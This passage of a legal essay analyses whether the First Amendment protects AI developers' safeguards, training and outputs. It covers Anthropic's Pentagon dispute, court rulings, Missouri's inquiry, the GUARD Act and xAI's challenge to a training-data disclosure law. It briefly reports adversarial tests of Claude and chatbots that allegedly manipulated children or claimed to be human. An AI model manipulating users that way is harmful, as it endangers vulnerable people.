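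FIRE and its partners had also cut some of their broadest claims by then. In March they had written that "everything that Claude does is speech-driven" and had treated Claude's guiding principles and the usage policy as the same thing. They had also imagined Claude having to answer no when a Pentagon official asked whether it is patriotic to oppose the war in Iran. The June version drops all three passages and relies more on Anthropic's public statements about its safeguards. The changes improved the brief. Hegseth had called for a more patriotic service, but he was demanding permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and that demand did not concern opinions about Iran.

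### Trained values, refusals and contract terms

Even in June, the coalition used "safeguards" for several things that Anthropic does at different stages. Anthropic trains values into the model, the model or a filter around it refuses particular requests, and Anthropic's contracts forbid certain uses whether or not the model would comply. The comparison with an editor is weaker for refusals than for training, and weakest for contracts.

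The editorial argument is most convincing for trained values. Anthropic's staff wrote the constitution, and if it were only an essay, a government order to rewrite it would clearly violate the First Amendment. It is harder to say whether that protection extends to a model trained on the text. A Lawfare article describes an AI constitution as "both a published statement of a company's values and an operative control mechanism". The government can regulate a control mechanism for what it does, even if its designers have strong views about it. But an order to train Claude to favour the administration would target the views expressed in Claude's answers, so the constitution's role as a control mechanism would hardly help the government defend the order.

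Whether a refusal resembles an editorial choice depends on what the user asked for. If Claude declines to write a racist pamphlet, Anthropic has decided not to produce certain words, much as a publisher might. That decision is deliberate, unlike the chance remarks of a chatbot character in *Garcia*. Özden cites independent tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 violated its constitution only 2 per cent of the time, even under long automated attempts to trick it. But if Claude declines to operate a piece of equipment, the refusal is more like a lock on the equipment than an editorial decision.

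A contract term is even further from an editorial choice. Suppose a company sells maps and forbids its customers to use them to plan bombing raids. The maps are speech, and so is the company's explanation of why it objects to bombing, but the restriction controls what buyers do with the maps and leaves their content unchanged. Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons expresses a moral view in the same way, as do many ordinary commercial terms that courts enforce or strike down without considering the First Amendment.

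Hegseth's ultimatum was about a contract term. Anthropic could in principle have accepted the term without changing Claude, and then nobody would have compelled the model to say anything new. It is less clear whether that would have satisfied the Pentagon. Hegseth also demanded "full, unrestricted access" to the models, and Anthropic stated in its complaint that it had neither trained nor tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. If access meant a model that never refused, Anthropic would have had to retrain Claude, and the compelled speech argument would be much stronger. The coalition assumed this reading without defending it.

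### The missile strike

The coalition's main example of compelled speech is a missile strike, which is an odd choice for a brief about speech. Without safeguards, the coalition wrote, the Pentagon could have Claude take in intelligence reports, identify targets, choose the weapons, and remotely start the attack, "all without human intervention in the process".

The early steps involve something like speech. If Claude summarises intelligence for an officer, or ranks a list of targets and gives reasons, the officer reads the result and may be persuaded by it. Forcing a company to produce such a report at least resembles forcing a consultant to write one. At the last step, Claude sends a launcher a signal that nobody reads and that matters only because a missile follows. *Moody* protects a company's own expressive activity, and it's hard to see what Anthropic would be expressing through that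 signal.

So the absence of a human, which makes the weapon most alarming, also makes the First Amendment argument weakest. Anthropic's own objection was largely practical. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan told the court that today's AI systems "are not capable of reliably carrying out lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic has every right to publish that engineering judgment. It is also sensible to refuse to supply a product that might kill the wrong people, but a brake manufacturer could refuse for the same reason without making an editorial choice.

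The coalition's surveillance example works better. In it, the Pentagon asks Claude to search social media for criticism of the government and then identify the anonymous posters. Claude would be writing information for an official to read, and Anthropic doesn't want to write it, so the example makes more sense as compelled speech. The coalition instead presented it as compelled silence, on the theory that removing the safeguard would silence Anthropic.

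A customer's demands also don't amount to compulsion on their own. The Pentagon can decline to buy a model that won't do what it wants, just as a school can decline to buy a textbook. The punishment attached to the Pentagon's demand might make it compulsion, so in practice the compelled speech argument depends heavily on the same facts as the retaliation claim.

### Özden's alternative: protect the training

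Doğa Özden, then a third-year student at Cornell Law School, thought the coalition had the right facts but relied on the wrong precedent. He preferred *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023). Lorie Smith, a web designer who opposed same-sex marriage, wanted to sell custom wedding websites, and Colorado's anti-discrimination law would have required her to make them for gay couples too. The Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force her to create expressive work with a message she rejected. Özden doesn't endorse the result, but he accepts it as law.

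Özden argues that Anthropic expresses itself when it writes the constitution and again when it trains Claude on it. Researchers exercise judgment throughout training, deciding how often the model should revise its responses, whether it is refusing too much, and when to stop before it becomes preachy. The trained model is the finished work, corresponding to Smith's website. Özden leaves open whether Claude's replies to users are Anthropic's speech, and his argument doesn't depend on the answer. This is an advantage because developers who claim their models' replies as their own speech risk defamation liability.

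He also found a gap in the coalition's position. If the First Amendment protects only outputs, the government could order Anthropic, perhaps under the Defense Production Act, to retrain Claude and hand over the weights, and then run the model itself. The outputs would no longer be Anthropic's speech, so Anthropic would have no First Amendment objection. A right against compelled training would cover that case.

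Özden tests the idea on two imagined laws from 2036. In his first example, a company called Murderbot sells robot bodyguards whose constitution sometimes permits deadly force, and they kill innocent people. Congress responds with a law that nobody may "knowingly train a civilian AI to kill people". Under Özden's theory, that law would face strict scrutiny, which he admits "seems harsh". The second law, the Patriotic AI Act, requires every model to support the administration's policies and express confidence in the president. The government could pass it if training had no protection, so Özden concludes that too much protection is better than none.

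Özden thinks Congress could deal with Murderbot by regulating the killing instead. If a law said that no civilian robot shall kill a person, the company could keep its constitution and comply by adding a filter or changing the hardware. This is the most useful part of his argument because it lets legislators address safety without judging anyone's values. But it also complicates his view of the Pentagon dispute. The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" names no value and doesn't mention training. Özden says that Anthropic could satisfy it only by rewriting the constitution, but he also says that a neutral rule that can be met only by retraining would probably face intermediate scrutiny. The Pentagon's demand might therefore face intermediate scrutiny too, and he needs Hegseth's and Michael's remarks about Anthropic's values to argue for strict scrutiny.

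The analogy with Smith has another weakness. Colorado had agreed that her websites would be expressive, so the Court never had to decide what makes a product expressive. The government would not concede that model weights are expressive. People can read a website, but they encounter Anthropic's views only through what Claude writes and refuses to write, not by reading the model's weights. It is therefore doubtful that a court could, as Özden hopes, protect training as expression while leaving the status of outputs open.

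### The rulings

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in the California case. She wrote that punishing the company for bringing public scrutiny to the government's position "is classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", as EFF (2026) reported. She also reasoned that if the Pentagon wanted complete operational control over its AI, it could have stopped using Claude, and that its actions went "far beyond what would be necessary" for that. She inferred that they were meant to make an example of Anthropic for its public stance.

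In late August the same court ruled for Anthropic on summary judgment. Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, treats the decision as a warning to officials who make flimsy allegations of security threats and attack companies on social media. The court again based its ruling on retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*. A judge can reach that result without deciding whether safeguards are editorial choices, because Anthropic had also stated its views explicitly. A forum post written before the designation, *Does the First Amendment protect Anthropic from Hegseth*, set out the argument from *Moody* and predicted that it might never come up.

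The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, agreed that the First Amendment "squarely protects" Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the designation was a serious sanction. But he found no causal connection between them, in a passage that Eugene Volokh reproduced for Reason. "The nub of this dispute was contractual," Katsas wrote. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had hired it anyway. In January 2026 Amodei published a long article urging safeguards on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only when Anthropic turned down the contract term.

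The timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's general views were not the cause. It is weaker evidence that Amodei's public refusal was not the cause, because he refused the day before Hegseth's announcement, although the Pentagon had already threatened penalties. Katsas also wrote that the First Amendment did not require the department to continue a contract it thought dangerous. That is true, but Lin's point was that the department had done much more than end a contract.

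Katsas did not ask, in that passage, whether refusing the term could itself be protected expression. If it could, his own finding that the department acted because Anthropic refused would supply the missing causal link. The editorial theory might have changed the result here. Anthropic came close to that theory when it argued that Hegseth had punished it for "expressing and adhering to" its views, in the words of AEI's *Anthropic and First Amendment Retaliation*. But the theory would have had to cover a contract term, the kind of safeguard that least resembles editing.

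According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority also accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The coalition had cited that same influence as evidence that Claude's answers reflect human editorial choices. An army that builds a model into its operations has reason to care who can change it, while a newspaper's control over its pages rarely threatens its buyers.

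The panel's third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have ruled for Anthropic because she concluded that the statute did not authorise the Pentagon's action, so she did not address the First Amendment question. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The panel's ruling still stood in mid-November. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's record pointed to a different kind of threat. If the full court agrees with Henderson or Frazier about the statute, Anthropic could win without any appeals court deciding whether its safeguards are speech.

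## Laws and official demands aimed at AI outputs

Lukianoff warned Congress about government control of AI two years before the Pentagon threatened Anthropic. On 6 February 2024, five months before the Supreme Court decided *Moody*, he told a House Judiciary subcommittee that regulatory overreach was the "most chilling threat" the government posed in the field (Lukianoff 2024, *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee, February 6, 2024*). He argued that in a panic over AI, a few people could end up deciding, in the name of "safety" or "alignment", which ideas and questions to permit everyone else. He feared a government monopoly on advanced AI, but thought it more likely that regulation would leave the field to a handful of favoured companies.

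Lukianoff complained that the biases of the expert class are often "baked into existing AI", and compared chatbots that refuse questions on prohibited topics to colleges that punish people for reading about racism. He wanted more competing models so that no single set of answers would become official fact. He invoked freedom to code and freedom of inquiry, but never claimed that a developer's refusals are editorial choices. His complaint is still compatible with that claim. FIRE had argued in *Moody* that a company's editing can be unfair and still be none of the government's business.

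### Missouri's inquiry into a presidential ranking

The Jerusalem Post reported that Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent letters to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in July 2025. An advocacy group had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents "from best to worst, specifically in regards to antisemitism". In the letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) alleged that three of the chatbots, including Microsoft's Copilot, ranked Donald Trump last and that one refused to answer. He wrote that he could not see how a system that works from objective facts would reach that result, since Trump had moved the US embassy to Jerusalem, signed the Abraham Accords and has Jewish relatives.

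Bailey asked for "voluntary compliance" with four requests. He asked whether Microsoft had ever designed its algorithms to disfavour people for their politics, and whether it had reason to believe they did so in practice. He also requested all its documents about suppressing or down-ranking material to produce a "deliberately curated response", and everything on the training data, weighting and design behind Trump's ranking, including any record of a decision to treat Trump differently.

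Bailey's legal theory was consumer fraud. Missouri's Merchandising Practices Act forbids deception in commerce, and he suspected that Microsoft was falsely marketing Copilot as a neutral finder of facts. But he quoted no advertisement in which Microsoft promised neutrality. He also hinted that Microsoft might lose the immunity that federal law gives to "neutral publishers" if Copilot's answers were biased. He presumably meant Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what other people post and does not require them to be neutral.

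In *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech*, FIRE called this censorship. It argued that Bailey had used a law meant for things like faulty toasters to investigate political speech, and that one sensitive answer could now get any developer investigated. Bailey never sued. FIRE thought his letter had "no doubt" pressed OpenAI to revise its answers, but FIRE gave no evidence that OpenAI had changed any. It also pointed out that Bailey had represented Missouri in *Murthy v. Missouri*, in which the state accused the Biden administration of pressuring platforms to remove posts about COVID-19.

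FIRE's proposed remedy, the SMART Act, would require federal officials to disclose their communications with chatbot companies about content. It would not have applied to Bailey, a state official, so FIRE suggested similar laws for the states.

Bailey's demand is very close to the facts of *Moody*. Like Texas, he was trying to correct a perceived political slant, and the majority held that a state may not do this by changing what private speakers say. But his aim was narrower and more partisan, since he objected to one answer about one politician, while Texas's law, at least on paper, protected every viewpoint. And a ranking of presidents from best to worst is an opinion, which makes it a poor subject for a fraud investigation.

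The comparison isn't perfect, because it's quite possible that nobody at Microsoft or OpenAI chose the ranking or knew about it. It may have been a by-product of training. But if a company changed the answer to satisfy Bailey, the state would have made a deliberate choice about political content, so the objection to his demand does not require the original ranking to be an editorial judgment. The procedure also differs, because Texas had passed a law, while Bailey had sent letters. A company that sued him would have had to persuade a judge that his request for voluntary compliance was really a threat.

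Missouri could have limited its investigation to false advertising. If Microsoft had advertised Copilot as politically neutral while training it to favour Democrats, the state could have punished that claim without dictating Copilot's answers about Trump.

Jim Jordan, who chaired the subcommittee that heard Lukianoff, was meanwhile pursuing technology companies for disadvantaging conservative views. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* described Bailey's complaint as "logically opposite", because it amounted to a complaint that chatbot makers were not censoring their models enough.

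### What FIRE told Kentucky about *Moody*

John Coleman, FIRE's legislative counsel for AI, presented the argument to Kentucky legislators on 12 January 2026, with slides titled *AI & the First Amendment* (2026). One slide lists types of regulation alongside precedents. For AI outputs, such as "recommendations, predictions, or decisions generated by AI", Coleman cited *Moody* and listed the likely practical effect as "AI outputs receive First Amendment protection."

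*Moody* did not decide whether the First Amendment protects AI outputs. The case was about companies arranging other people's posts, and the majority sent even that dispute back to the lower courts. Justice Barrett raised a question about AI tools but did not answer it. Coleman could fairly have told the legislators that the majority's reasoning supports protection for a developer's deliberate rules about what its model says, and that the law on everything else a model produces is unsettled. He was more careful about age checks, writing only that they "will raise serious constitutional concerns".

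Coleman also listed the wrong right beside *Moody*, giving the principle as the rights "to share & receive information". Kagan's reasoning protects a company's own expression, while listeners' rights rest on other cases, such as the one about the *Peking Review*. The word "decisions" is also far too broad. If a bank uses a model to reject a loan applicant, that is a decision generated by AI, and nobody thinks *Moody* shields it from discrimination law. Coleman presumably agrees, because on a later slide he lists anti-discrimination law among the existing remedies for harm from AI.

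### The GUARD Act

In October 2025 a bipartisan group of senators led by Josh Hawley introduced the GUARD Act, which would regulate chatbots nationwide. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved an amended version on 30 April 2026 and reported it to the full Senate on 11 May, which put it on the calendar for a vote. The bill will expire unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

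The case for the GUARD Act rests on the deaths of children who used AI chatbots. Parents of children who had killed or harmed themselves watched the committee vote, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). "This has got to stop," Hawley told the committee after sharing the families' accounts (Medill, 2026). In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) reported on Cynthia Montoya of Colorado, whose daughter Juliana started using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. In their findings, the bill's sponsors describe AI companions that manipulate emotions and exploit children's "developmental vulnerabilities". They also call protecting children from such products a compelling governmental interest, which strict scrutiny requires.

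Coleman criticized the bill in a RealClearPolitics column that The Blaze republished as *Overzealous AI regulation is a danger to free speech* (2026). He objected to its access limits, its rules on what chatbots may say, and the disclosures it requires. Some of these objections apply better to the bill as Hawley introduced it than to the version the committee had just approved.

The amended text of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) would require companies to freeze every existing AI companion account until the user proved they were an adult, recheck ages periodically, and bar everyone under 18. Coleman objected that age checks destroy anonymity, and asked whether a woman in an abusive relationship would still seek a chatbot's advice if she had to identify herself first. The original bill required age checks for all chatbots, but the committee limited the requirement to companions. His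 example still applies to some extent, because the bill's definition of a companion includes a chatbot that simulates "emotional interaction" and takes part in exchanges "involving emotional disclosures from the user". A general assistant might do both if she confided in it. Other civil liberties groups have also called the bill's language overly broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

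In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, but in 2025 it applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check users' ages. Most conversations with an AI companion are not pornographic, so the video game case is probably the closer precedent, which helps FIRE. The bill also has no exception for parental consent.

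The bill would require developers to program every public chatbot not to claim to be human, and it would bar any chatbot from representing itself, even indirectly, as a licensed professional such as a therapist. Coleman argued that dictating how chatbots respond intrudes on editorial judgment. He has a point about fiction. A developer that trains a model to play a doctor in a story has made a deliberate creative choice, and the bill makes no exception for it. But Congress has a much better reason to stop characters from insisting that they are real people, as Garcia alleged they did, than Bailey had for wanting a different ranking.

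**Disclosures.** The chatbot would have to begin each conversation with a notice that it is not human. The original bill also required this notice every 30 minutes, but the committee dropped that requirement. The chatbot would also have to tell users, at the start and at regular intervals, that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services and that they should consult a licensed professional. Coleman called the disclaimers compelled speech that alters "the content and flow of communication itself". The first notice is short and plainly true, so it would have a good chance under *Zauderer*, if that test applies outside advertising. The second has a weaker case, because a chatbot that explains a tax form is arguably providing a financial service, and the company would have to repeat the disclaimer even to people asking about unrelated topics such as poetry.

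Coleman cited the original bill's penalties of up to $100,000 per violation and objected to its ban on chatbots that "encourage" or "promote" certain speech. The amended version raises the maximum to $250,000 but narrows the offence to companies that know, or recklessly disregard, that their chatbot "solicits, induces, or coerces minors" to commit suicide, self-harm or violence. A separate offence covers sexual material for minors. The narrower wording weakens his objection considerably. A ban on promoting suicide might have covered a chatbot that explained the case for assisted dying to an adult, but soliciting a child's suicide is much closer to speech that the government may already punish.

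Coleman added that developers cannot predict or control every output, and that this "is not a defect". This unpredictability is a good reason not to punish a company for each bad reply, and the requirement of knowledge or recklessness partly addresses that concern. But it is hard to reconcile with his complaint that the bill regulates "the protected editorial decisions of developers", because a developer that could not have predicted a reply did not make an editorial decision about it.

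Some state bills interfere with developers' choices more directly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) singles out proposals that would forbid developers to train chatbots to provide "emotional support". Unlike the GUARD Act, which would keep minors away from one kind of product, such a ban would also change what adults hear. It would also restrict training, where developers choose most deliberately how their models behave, so FIRE's editorial argument is much more convincing here. FIRE also called the rule "amorphous", and it's unclear whether a chatbot would break it by offering condolences to a user after a death in the family.

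### X.AI v. Bonta and the duty to describe training data

A developer can lose even when a court agrees that a law burdens its speech. California's AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data, covering twelve topics, including who owns the data, whether it is copyrighted or contains personal information, and whether the developer cleaned it and why. Elon Musk's company xAI sued three days before the law took effect on 1 January 2026, arguing that California was forcing it to speak and to give up trade secrets.

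On 4 March Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law during the case. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI products. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a disclosure rule must directly advance a substantial government interest and go no further than necessary. He doubted that a dataset summary would be useless to every consumer. Someone with medical questions, for example, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data.

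Bernal was inclined to think that the law would pass the milder *Zauderer* test, but he did not apply it because he considered it a poor fit outside misleading advertising. He still ruled for California, though he wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, of eventually winning. xAI's evidence was thin, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quoted his complaint about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

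xAI's closest approach to an editorial argument was its claim that California was trying to change the viewpoints of its chatbot, Grok, by targeting the data behind them. Bernal found nothing in the law to support this. The remark about biased data that xAI quoted came from a labour federation that had backed the bill, not from a legislator. If a legislator had written something like Bailey's letter, xAI would have had much better evidence.

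Eighteen months earlier, a different California disclosure law had fared worse. It required social media companies to report how they handled certain categories of content. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that these reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny, and found the requirement likely unconstitutional. A company can usually say where it bought its data without taking a position on a contested subject, as it must when it explains what it counts as hate speech. But AB 2013 also requires companies to disclose the purpose of any data cleaning. If xAI had removed articles because it thought they were propaganda, it would have to explain a choice that looks a lot like an editor's, which resembles the duty to explain removals in *Moody*.

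The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that the court had published no decision by 28 November and that the disclosure duty remained in force. xAI wants strict scrutiny, while California wants a more lenient test than Bernal used. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Free speech organisations do not all side with xAI. The Knight First Amendment Institute argued in its brief that transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens (described in *xAI v. Bonta*, Knight Institute, 2026).

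### Which laws FIRE accepts

FIRE does not want AI to be exempt from law. In a statement on the 2025 legislative sessions, it said existing laws cover fraud, forgery, discrimination and defamation, whatever tool someone uses to commit them. Coleman's slides also list consumer protection and deceptive trade practices. Someone who uses a chatbot to write a fraudulent email has committed fraud, and FIRE sees no need for a new statute.

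FIRE wants liability to fall on the wrongdoer rather than on "the informational or communicative tools they use." That principle settles the email case, but not the case of a chatbot that harms its own user, where no third party has misused the tool. *The case for treating adults as adults* sets out FIRE's opposition to suits against OpenAI over adult users' psychological distress, on the ground that courts have long refused to hold speakers liable for such effects. FIRE also opposes a New York bill, S 5668, that would fine chatbot providers when a "misleading" or "harmful" reply causes harm. *Same old playbook, new target* calls the bill a broad misinformation law. Under the bill, a provider could be fined for a true statement that upset someone, whereas fraud requires a knowing falsehood told for gain.

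FIRE accepts compelled disclosure only within narrow limits. *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* accepts that the government may require plain facts in commercial speech, such as meat's country of origin, to prevent deception. It rejects blanket labels and watermarks for AI-generated content, partly because they would make honest users look deceptive while bad actors evaded them. AB 2013 would be a hard case under FIRE's exception. The summaries it requires are mostly factual and help customers, but California did not need to show that any developer had deceived anyone.

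Rules about safety procedures require a company to test for dangers, report them or plan for them, without dictating its model's opinions. FIRE has objected to the regular risk reports that a Texas bill would have required, but only as applied to a model's "expressive output" or its use for protected speech. It is not obvious how that objection would apply to a report on whether a model can help someone build a weapon. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that supports California in the xAI case, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against chemical and biological misuse. It adds that without disclosure, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has removed that data.

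Existing laws are a weak substitute for such rules, because prosecuting someone after an attack cannot help the people it killed. FIRE is open to new legislation where "gaps truly exist", if it is narrow and concerns conduct. How much legislation the courts allow may depend on xAI's appeal. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger the transparency rules in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which concern the safety of advanced AI. Salib's fear that safety laws would fail strict scrutiny would then extend to laws that only require developers to provide information.
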